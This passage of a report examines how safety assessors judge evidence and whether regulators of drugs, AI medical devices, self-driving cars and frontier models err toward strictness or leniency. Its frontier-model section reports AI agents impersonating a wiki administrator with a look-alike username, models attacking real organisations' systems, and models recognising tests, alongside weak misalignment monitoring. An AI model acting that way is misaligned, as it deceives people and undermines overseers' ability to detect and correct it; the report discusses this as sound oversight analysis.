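Every statement may be true, but the page is almost useless. Only 200 of the 5,000 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 96 percent accurate. The 85 percent comes from different images, and the heat map shows a success that the developer chose. The assessor could ask for this page instead:

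| | Classifier | Range compatible with the test (95 percent) | Radiologists on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found, fixed machines | 173 of 189 (92%) | 87–95% | 178 of 189 (94%) |
| Collapsed lungs found, portable machines | 11 of 11 (100%) | 76–100% | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| False alarms, fixed machines | 228 of 4,700 (5%) | 4–6% | 94 of 4,700 (2%) |
| False alarms, portable machines | 12 of 100 (12%) | 6–20% | 3 of 100 (3%) |

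> The standard is to find 90 percent of collapsed lungs. In the hospitals that plan to buy the classifier, 40 percent of chest X-rays come from portable machines. The classifier missed 16 collapsed lungs and was more than 90 percent confident that nine of those lungs were healthy. The developer selected the images. The test included no infants.

The new page changes the decision. On fixed machines, the range extends below the standard. If the assessor had no view beforehand, she should put the chance that the classifier finds fewer than 90 percent of collapsed lungs there at about 28 percent, far above her 5 percent threshold. The perfect score on portable machines is still based on only eleven images. The radiologists raised far fewer false alarms than the classifier on the same images. The nine confident misses are a reason not to use the confidence scores to decide which scans a doctor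 can skip.

The new page could simply make assessors stricter, like layout B. To check this, an agency could prepare both pages for this classifier and for one that easily meets the standard. It could then give each assessor one of the four pages and see whether the new layout increases the gap between the probabilities assessors assign to the two classifiers.

### Recording a judgement first

The order in which people see things also affects their judgement. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans either alone or with advice from an AI. Of the plans written after advice, 25 percent were more than 80 percent similar to the AI's text, compared with 1 percent of those written without advice. Receiving advice also made people more confident in the AI.

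One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 Americans recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to choose their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

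In cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately did so only 8 percent of the time, and those with a forcing function did so 27 percent of the time. The forcing function therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment does not show whether the suggestions or the explanations misled people.

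Across all the meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy, with about 57 percent correct with it and 56 percent without. This is possible because people also used the AI less when it was right. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, they picked the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 48 percent of the time with forcing and 64 percent without. Forcing thus lowered reliance in general, as layout B lowers acceptance, but it lowered reliance on wrong advice much more, so people also became better at telling right advice from wrong.

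Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who gave a design better ratings tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency should not choose a procedure by asking its staff which one they like. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment is stronger evidence for making people stop and think in general than for making them decide first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

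Deciding first may also make an assessor stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in people's first answer was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs. That is reasonable if their confidence is justified, but it makes confident mistakes harder to correct. An assessor can reduce this risk by writing down a probability instead of a verdict, along with the evidence that would change her mind.

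For a safety case, a colleague would have to prepare a file with the system description, the standard and the raw test records, but not the developer's argument. The assessor would record her probability and her main doubts, then read the argument and record her probability again. This takes extra time, and some raw records make little sense without the developer's explanation, so the agency might reserve it for the few claims that matter most.

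### Hiding irrelevant information

Forensic scientists have a related problem, because a detective's opinion can influence how an examiner sees a fingerprint. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match several years earlier. The examiners did not know this, and were told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched when it linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Although told to ignore this background, only one of the five still called the prints a match.

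Five people is a very small sample, and the story was unusually suggestive. But they were professionals doing their normal work, which makes them better stand-ins for assessors than most online volunteers. Some forensic laboratories now give examiners information in stages, holding back the details most likely to bias them until the end or leaving them out entirely.

A safety agency could at first withhold from its assessors the developer's name, the planned release date and the verdicts of other agencies. It could also hide whether the method is new or long established, because reactions to identical errors depended strongly on whether the method was conventional. But some of this information is relevant. A developer with three earlier faulty submissions deserves more suspicion, and an independent foreign test is evidence.

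Revealing the information later solves part of this problem. Suppose an assessor puts the probability that a system is unsafe at 4 percent, then learns which company made it and lowers her estimate to 1 percent. The agency can then check whether the company's record justifies cutting the estimate to a quarter. If she had known the company's name from the start, nobody could have seen how much it affected her.

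### Accountability for the process

An agency can judge its assessors by how they reach decisions or by what happens afterwards. Judging them by single outcomes is unfair even to excellent assessors. If an assessor approves 100 systems and correctly estimates that each has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe, there is still an 87 percent chance that at least one will prove unsafe. If one unsafe approval would end her career, she has a strong reason to reject systems she believes are safe enough.

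Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. The audience must also be well informed, hold views they do not know, and care more about accuracy and reasoning than about a particular result. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to agree with it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend their decision.

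An assessor whose director has publicly welcomed a new technology is therefore accountable in the wrong way. It would be better for someone with no known view on the product to check a random sample of reviews, including both approvals and rejections. The main danger is that assessors will fill in every form without thinking about the system, much as happened with the Nimrod safety case. The checker should therefore rework part of the analysis from the original records instead of confirming that each form is complete. The agency should still look at outcomes, but across many judgements, for example by calculating a Brier score.

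### Independent estimates before discussion

Assessors can correct one another's errors only if they do not all make the same ones. Suppose three assessors privately estimate the probability that a system is unsafe at 2, 4 and 12 percent. The average is 6 percent, above their threshold of 5 percent. If the most senior assessor announces her estimate first, and the others each move halfway towards it, the estimates become 2, 3 and 7 percent. The average falls to 4 percent and the system passes, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

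Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found a similar effect in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Switzerland to estimate the same facts about geography and crime several times. When students saw one another's estimates, their answers became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve.

Private estimates take little time, since each assessor only has to write down a number and some reasons before the meeting. Most of the extra time goes into having several people study the same file. Their estimates will also be less independent if they have all read the same misleading summary, so the agency could ask each assessor to begin with a different part of the evidence. The group should not simply average the numbers, because the assessor who said 12 percent may have found a fault that the others missed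 and need to hear about before they vote.

### Practice cases with prompt feedback

People can learn to state better probabilities, up to a point. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites research on such training going back more than 40 years. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not to others. An agency should therefore use practice cases that closely resemble its real work, and it may not need many sessions.

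In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial course on 70 intelligence analysts. Analysts are among the closest stand-ins for safety assessors because their job is to judge incomplete evidence. They were overconfident when giving ranges for unknown quantities, and afterwards they were better calibrated. But when choosing between two answers, they started out underconfident, and the course made them more so. The course seems to have taught them to be less confident in general instead of helping them recognise when they were right.

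This is the same difference as between layouts B and C, and an agency can check for it in its own training. If assessors lower their confidence equally for safe and unsafe systems, they have learned only to be cautious. Feedback also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants had 20 practice cases with answers and learned the result of every later case, yet confidence scores did not make them more accurate.

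Assessors learn least from practice about the small probabilities that matter most for approval. If a perfectly calibrated assessor gives each of 40 cases a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, there is a 13 percent chance that none will prove unsafe, and she might conclude that she had been too strict. An agency can partly reduce this problem by asking for probabilities on many smaller questions with clear answers, such as whether a product passed a later test or whether a cited document supports a claim.

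### Practices compared

| Practice | Effect on calibration | Who was tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures to reduce algorithm aversion | Raise trust whether or not the system is good | Participants in 32 experiments (Capogrosso and colleagues) | Good for greater use, none for calibration |
| Overall accuracy figure | Can help people compare systems, but not spot individual errors | 196 members of the public judging systems (Newen and colleagues); 272 taking advice (Behzad and colleagues) | Moderate |
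| Margins of error and a human baseline | Should improve it | Nobody in these experiments | Arithmetic only |
| Confidence scores and results by type of case | Improve it if accurate, mislead people if overconfident | 72 and 272 members of the public taking advice (Zhang and colleagues; Behzad and colleagues) | Moderate |
| Explanations | Little benefit on average, and can raise acceptance of wrong answers | 7,706 people in the main comparison (Haag) | Fairly strong that the benefit is small |
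| Longer answers | Raise confidence without improving discrimination | 179 members of the public judging answers (Steyvers and colleagues) | Moderate |
| Wording that matches real confidence | Probably improves it | The same 179 people | Weak, because simulated |
| Disclosed limits | Small and inconsistent | 418 members of the public judging outputs (Ventura and colleagues) | Moderate that the effect is small |
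| Judging first, or another forced pause | Lowers reliance, especially on wrong advice | 199 members of the public taking advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | Moderate for pauses in general, weak for judging first |
| Hiding irrelevant information | Should remove a source of bias | Five fingerprint examiners | Weak for safety reviews |
| Accountability for the process | Can make people more self-critical, under certain conditions | Participants in many experiments, none reviewing a safety case | Moderate in general, weak for assessors |
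| Independent estimates before discussion | Prevent false agreement | 144 students estimating facts | Moderate for simple facts, weak for assessors |
| Practice cases with feedback | Improve it on similar tasks, but may only lower confidence | 70 intelligence analysts and earlier volunteers | Moderate, with limited transfer to other tasks |

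## Whether regulators have been too strict or too lenient

Practice cases show how well assessors judge in an exercise. Checking whether regulators have been too strict or too lenient in their real work would require comparing their probability estimates for systems with what later happened. Agencies rarely publish such estimates, and even if they did, many of the outcomes would be missing.

### The missing outcomes

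Suppose an agency has reviewed 1,000 systems. Several years later, its records look like this:

| | Proved unsafe | Proved safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Rejected | ? | ? | 200 |

The agency's records would look the same whether 190 of the rejected systems would have proved unsafe or only ten. If it was 190, the agency has done well. If it was ten, the rejected systems were no more dangerous than the accepted ones (5 percent in each group), and the agency could have done as well by choosing at random.

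The top row can also mislead, because a system with a fault that nobody notices stays in the "safe" column. The overall failure rate also doesn't show the highest risk an assessor will accept. If she is calibrated and accepts any system with up to a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, fewer than 5 percent of the systems she accepts should fail, because most will be safer than her limit. Checking whether she keeps to that limit means looking at the systems she judged to be near it, which is possible only if she wrote down her probabilities.

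An agency can estimate how some rejected systems would have turned out by assigning cases to assessors at random. Suppose a strict assessor accepts 70 of 100 systems, two of which prove unsafe, and a lenient assessor accepts 80 of another 100, five of which prove unsafe. If the lenient assessor would have accepted everything the strict one did, the ten extra systems include about three unsafe ones. That is 30 percent, far above a 5 percent limit, although the agency would need many more cases to rule out chance. The agency could also track rejected products that other countries accepted, or let a rejected X-ray classifier run in the background at a few hospitals without showing doctors its output.

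### Whether drug approval is too strict

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, avoided the problem by studying the approval standard instead of the decisions. American drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck. They asked what chance would do the least harm to patients.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version. The harm of rejecting an effective drug depends on the severity of the disease. They measured severity by adding the number of deaths from the disease in a year to the years that people lived with disability because of it, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died from it. The result runs from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). To measure the harm of approving an ineffective drug, they applied the same formula to the harmful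 effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07.

They also assumed that half of all drugs reaching a trial work, and counted the harm done during the trial itself, since a larger trial exposes more people to a bad drug and delays a good one. They then calculated which trial size and pass mark would do the least expected harm. Some of the results were:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
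|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5 percent threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases examined and too lenient for the other five. The 2019 version gives threshold ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

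The acceptance thresholds differ from these percentages and come from putting the two costs into the formula *R* / (*A* + *R*). For pancreatic cancer the result is 0.71/0.78, so a drug would be worth approving even if there were a 91 percent chance that it did nothing. For prostate cancer the threshold is 0.05/0.12, or 42 percent.

Those thresholds are probably too high. The analysis counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, although the effective drugs it models have only a modest effect. If such a drug removed a tenth of the burden, the threshold for pancreatic cancer would fall from 91 to about 50 percent. The analysis also compares its ideal thresholds with a fixed convention, but according to UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA can accept a higher risk of failure for patients with few other options.

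The standard can also affect which drugs companies submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) accounts for what companies privately know about their drugs and what they stand to gain from approval. It assumes that final-stage trials cost $50 million, which a company would hesitate to spend on a drug it expected to fail. This simplified model also suggested loosening the FDA's standard in one case.

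Applying the method to learned systems would require three things that drug regulators have and most AI assessors lack:

- **Costs for both mistakes.** An agency could estimate these for an X-ray classifier from delayed and missed diagnoses. For a frontier model that might contribute to a catastrophe, the answer would depend almost entirely on a guess about how bad the catastrophe would be.
- **The share of submitted systems that are unsafe.** An even split is a convenient assumption for drug trials, but there is no reason to expect it for software. A developer who can cheaply rerun a test until the system passes also has less reason to hold back a bad product.
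- **The error rates of the review.** A randomised trial has error rates that a statistician can calculate in advance. An agency reviewing a safety case would have to measure its own, for example with seeded faults.

Even then, the result would apply only to the standard. An assessor can read the evidence perfectly and still reject too many products because the rule she has to follow is too strict.

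### AI medical devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of them used generative AI or a large language model. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 96 percent of the 1,247 devices on an earlier list had come through the 510(k) clearance route.

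To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, it does not have to run a new study on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of products, each cleared because it resembles the last. An assessor may therefore correctly judge a classifier equivalent to an older one even though no one has shown that either helps patients.

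*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. By then, 43 of them (4.8 percent) had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
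| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Recall rates don't clearly show that the FDA was too lenient in clearing devices without a clinical study. These devices had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but the difference shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Their statistical method pulls uncertain effects towards zero, though, so the true difference could be larger.

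Recall rates differed more clearly between devices that combined software with hardware (12.1 percent) and standalone software (2.1 percent). Some reported problems, such as overheating or faulty packaging, were unrelated to learning from data. The most common type of problem among recalled devices concerned how people used them.

A study also has to be informative to be useful. Of the 13 recalled devices that had a study, only four came with details of the study's design and only two with results by age group, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which examined the same 903 devices.

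Recalls are a poor measure of whether a device was safe enough to clear. A manufacturer may recall a good product over a small fault. A classifier that misses one collapsed lung in five may never be recalled, because each hospital sees too few misses to notice the problem. The devices authorised in 2024 had also had little time to fail.

The best-documented weakness in this record is that American law lets most medical devices onto the market because they resemble devices already sold. This was a deliberate choice to get products to patients sooner. The FDA's reviewers may also have misjudged evidence, but the recall figures cannot show whether they did, because nobody outside the agency knows how likely the reviewers thought each device was to fail. The reviewers may have seen evidence that the public summaries leave out.

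There is no clear sign of a conflict of interest in these figures either. Manufacturers of 437 of the devices were eligible to use an accredited outside reviewer instead of the FDA. Of these devices, 5.5 percent were recalled, compared with 4.1 percent of the rest, but after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the eligible devices seemed, if anything, less likely to be recalled. This is only weak evidence, because eligible manufacturers may not have used an outside reviewer.

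### Automated vehicles

California approves self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. In August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines.

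On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It called the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented their safety and had not shown the department video of the dragging. Cruise disputed the claim about the video, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

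One terrible crash does not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on average, so it does not show that the commission was too lenient in August. Nobody will find out whether the cars were more dangerous, because the company never resumed its driverless service. The suspension is better evidence of a problem with access to information, since an assessor who depends on a company to report its own crashes cannot judge them well if the company leaves out the worst part. One commissioner who voted for the expansion had once worked as a lawyer for Cruise, which raised the question of a conflict of interest but does not show that anyone misread the evidence.

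Waymo received the same permission and has a much better record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

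The advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though one of the researchers said the city had too little data for a reliable comparison. A regulator who had approved the cars for San Francisco because of their record in Phoenix would have overestimated how much safer they would be there than human drivers.

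Waymo's own figures are newer and more favourable. In September 2026 it reported 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, which would make the cars more than five times as safe by this measure, compared with about three times as safe by the institute's count of crashes. The Chinese and South Korean survey respondents wanted deaths to be four to five times rarer, so whether Waymo meets even that standard depends on which measure is used.

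Deaths are still too rare to show whether regulators have been too strict or too lenient. Even if nobody had died in the 271 million miles that Waymo's figures cover, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American average for human drivers.

Crash figures also leave out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that does not end in a crash. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told ABC7 San Francisco that companies did not have to report incidents such as the traffic jam on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars blocked streets in the city. Because of this gap in the law, assessors may not learn about such incidents when they judge how safe a system is.

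Regulators deliberately approved self-driving cars in stages, before anyone could prove that they were safer than human drivers. This policy seems to have been right for Waymo, which could not otherwise have accumulated the miles that now support its safety claims, but it also exposed San Francisco to the risks of Cruise's cars.

### Frontier models

No assessor in the United States has had the power to block a frontier model from the market the way the FDA can block a drug. California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Outside assessors therefore rarely have the power to be too strict about which models they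 allow, though their assessments can still be too lenient.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the clearest public record of such a judgement. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

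An argument that relies on a model's limited ability has to be made again for every stronger model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve. METR still judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Automating research is a different ability from deceiving a monitor, but an assessor who wants to rule out either needs tests that the model still fails.

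Neither METR's verdict nor Anthropic's can be judged by the absence of a catastrophe. A year without one is 99 percent likely if the annual risk is 1 percent, and still 90 percent likely if the risk is 10 percent. One such year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by only 1.1.

Smaller incidents are more informative. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests did not prevent its models from attacking real organisations' systems. METR (2026) had anticipated part of the problem in March, when it doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, because models may recognise when they are being tested.

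OpenAI was slow to disclose at least one incident. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. In May, they imitated one of the site's administrators by swapping a letter in the username for a near-identical Cyrillic one. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), the public learned of this only around early September, and OpenAI seems to have known for months. An assessor who judged OpenAI's models from public reports in June or July would have trusted them too much, through no fault of her own.

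Lack of access explains much of the uncertainty in this record, but more access does not remove it. Anthropic shared far more with METR for the November assessment than for the October review, and METR still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's harsh criticism of the August report suggests that it does not simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. But an assessor without such ties might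 have been harsher, and the criticism does not change Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority.

### The case for each charge

The best evidence that regulators are too strict comes from drugs and cars. For most of the deadliest diseases, the conventional standard for approving drugs seems to reject too many that work. If Waymo's safety advantage holds elsewhere, a city that keeps its cars out has roughly 140 avoidable crashes for every 50 million miles that people drive instead. Regulators are unlikely to notice these losses. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, says that people who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". The argument is weaker for products that nobody has tried. Cruise's cars did not do as well as Waymo's, so Waymo's record does not show how safe another company's cars would have been.

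The case that regulators have been too lenient is strongest for frontier models. A manufacturer can recall a faulty scanner, but the worst harm from a misaligned model may be irreversible, so assessors cannot rely on learning from failures. Their confidence depends largely on the models' limited capabilities, and the models are becoming more capable. AI companies also control much of the evidence and have disclosed some failures late. However, none of the known incidents was a catastrophe, and METR's best guess was that the risk had been low.

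In each field, the rules and the information available to regulators explain more of their strictness or leniency than any demonstrated error of judgement does. Making reviewers of AI devices more suspicious would do little to correct leniency if the law still required them to clear anything equivalent to an older product. Mandatory incident reports would help assessors of frontier models more than a course on calibration would. However, the records are too poor to show whether assessors judge well.

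### What assessors should record now

An assessor can make her judgements scoreable by writing down a few things before she knows the outcome. In the earlier example, she put the chance that the X-ray classifier falls short on fixed machines at about 28 percent. Her record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The event, the deadline and who will check | The classifier finds fewer than 90 percent of collapsed lungs on fixed machines, when three hospitals run it in the background for two years |
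| Probability | 28 percent |
| Acceptance threshold | 5 percent |
| Main reasons | It found 173 of 189 collapsed lungs, and the developer chose the images |
| What would change her mind | 940 found out of 1,000 on images that the hospitals chose |
| Conditions | Current version, adults only, no access to the training data |
| Verdict, and what limited it | Rejected. She would have preferred approval for three hospitals, but the rules did not allow it |

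If the classifier does well in the background test, the last row helps the agency see whether she was too pessimistic or whether the rules left her no way to act on a moderate doubt. The conditions matter because an update to the classifier would make the outcome a poor test of her original estimate.

A claim about risk has to refer to a specific event. The researcher Ajeya Cotra complains that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely", while its supporting claims use "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026,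 the company was calling it "low". A reader can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose tenfold. An assessor who uses such words should state the range of probabilities each one stands for.

Catastrophes are too rare for assessors' forecasts of them to be scored, but assessors can also predict smaller events that bear on the risk. METR could have given a probability that Anthropic would report another unauthorised action by one of its models within six months, or that a new model would pass a named test by a certain date. Badly wrong forecasts of such events would be a reason to doubt an assessor's judgement about catastrophes, although accurate ones would not prove that judgement right.

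Secrecy does not have to prevent any of this, since an assessor can state a probability without revealing the evidence behind it. If a developer objected even to that, the assessor could give a third party a sealed copy of the estimate to hold until the deadline.

An agency would need many records before it could draw conclusions. Suppose its assessors give every system a 5 percent chance of being unsafe when the true rate is 10 percent, and the agency concludes that they are miscalibrated only if calibrated assessors would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. It would notice the error about 38 percent of the time with 50 records and about 86 percent of the time with 200. The FDA's list of AI devices grew by 163 in its latest year, so at that rate the FDA could collect 200 predictions in about 15 months, although it would have to wait longer for the outcomes. Evaluators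 of frontier models see far fewer systems, so they would have to pool their records and define each event in the same way.
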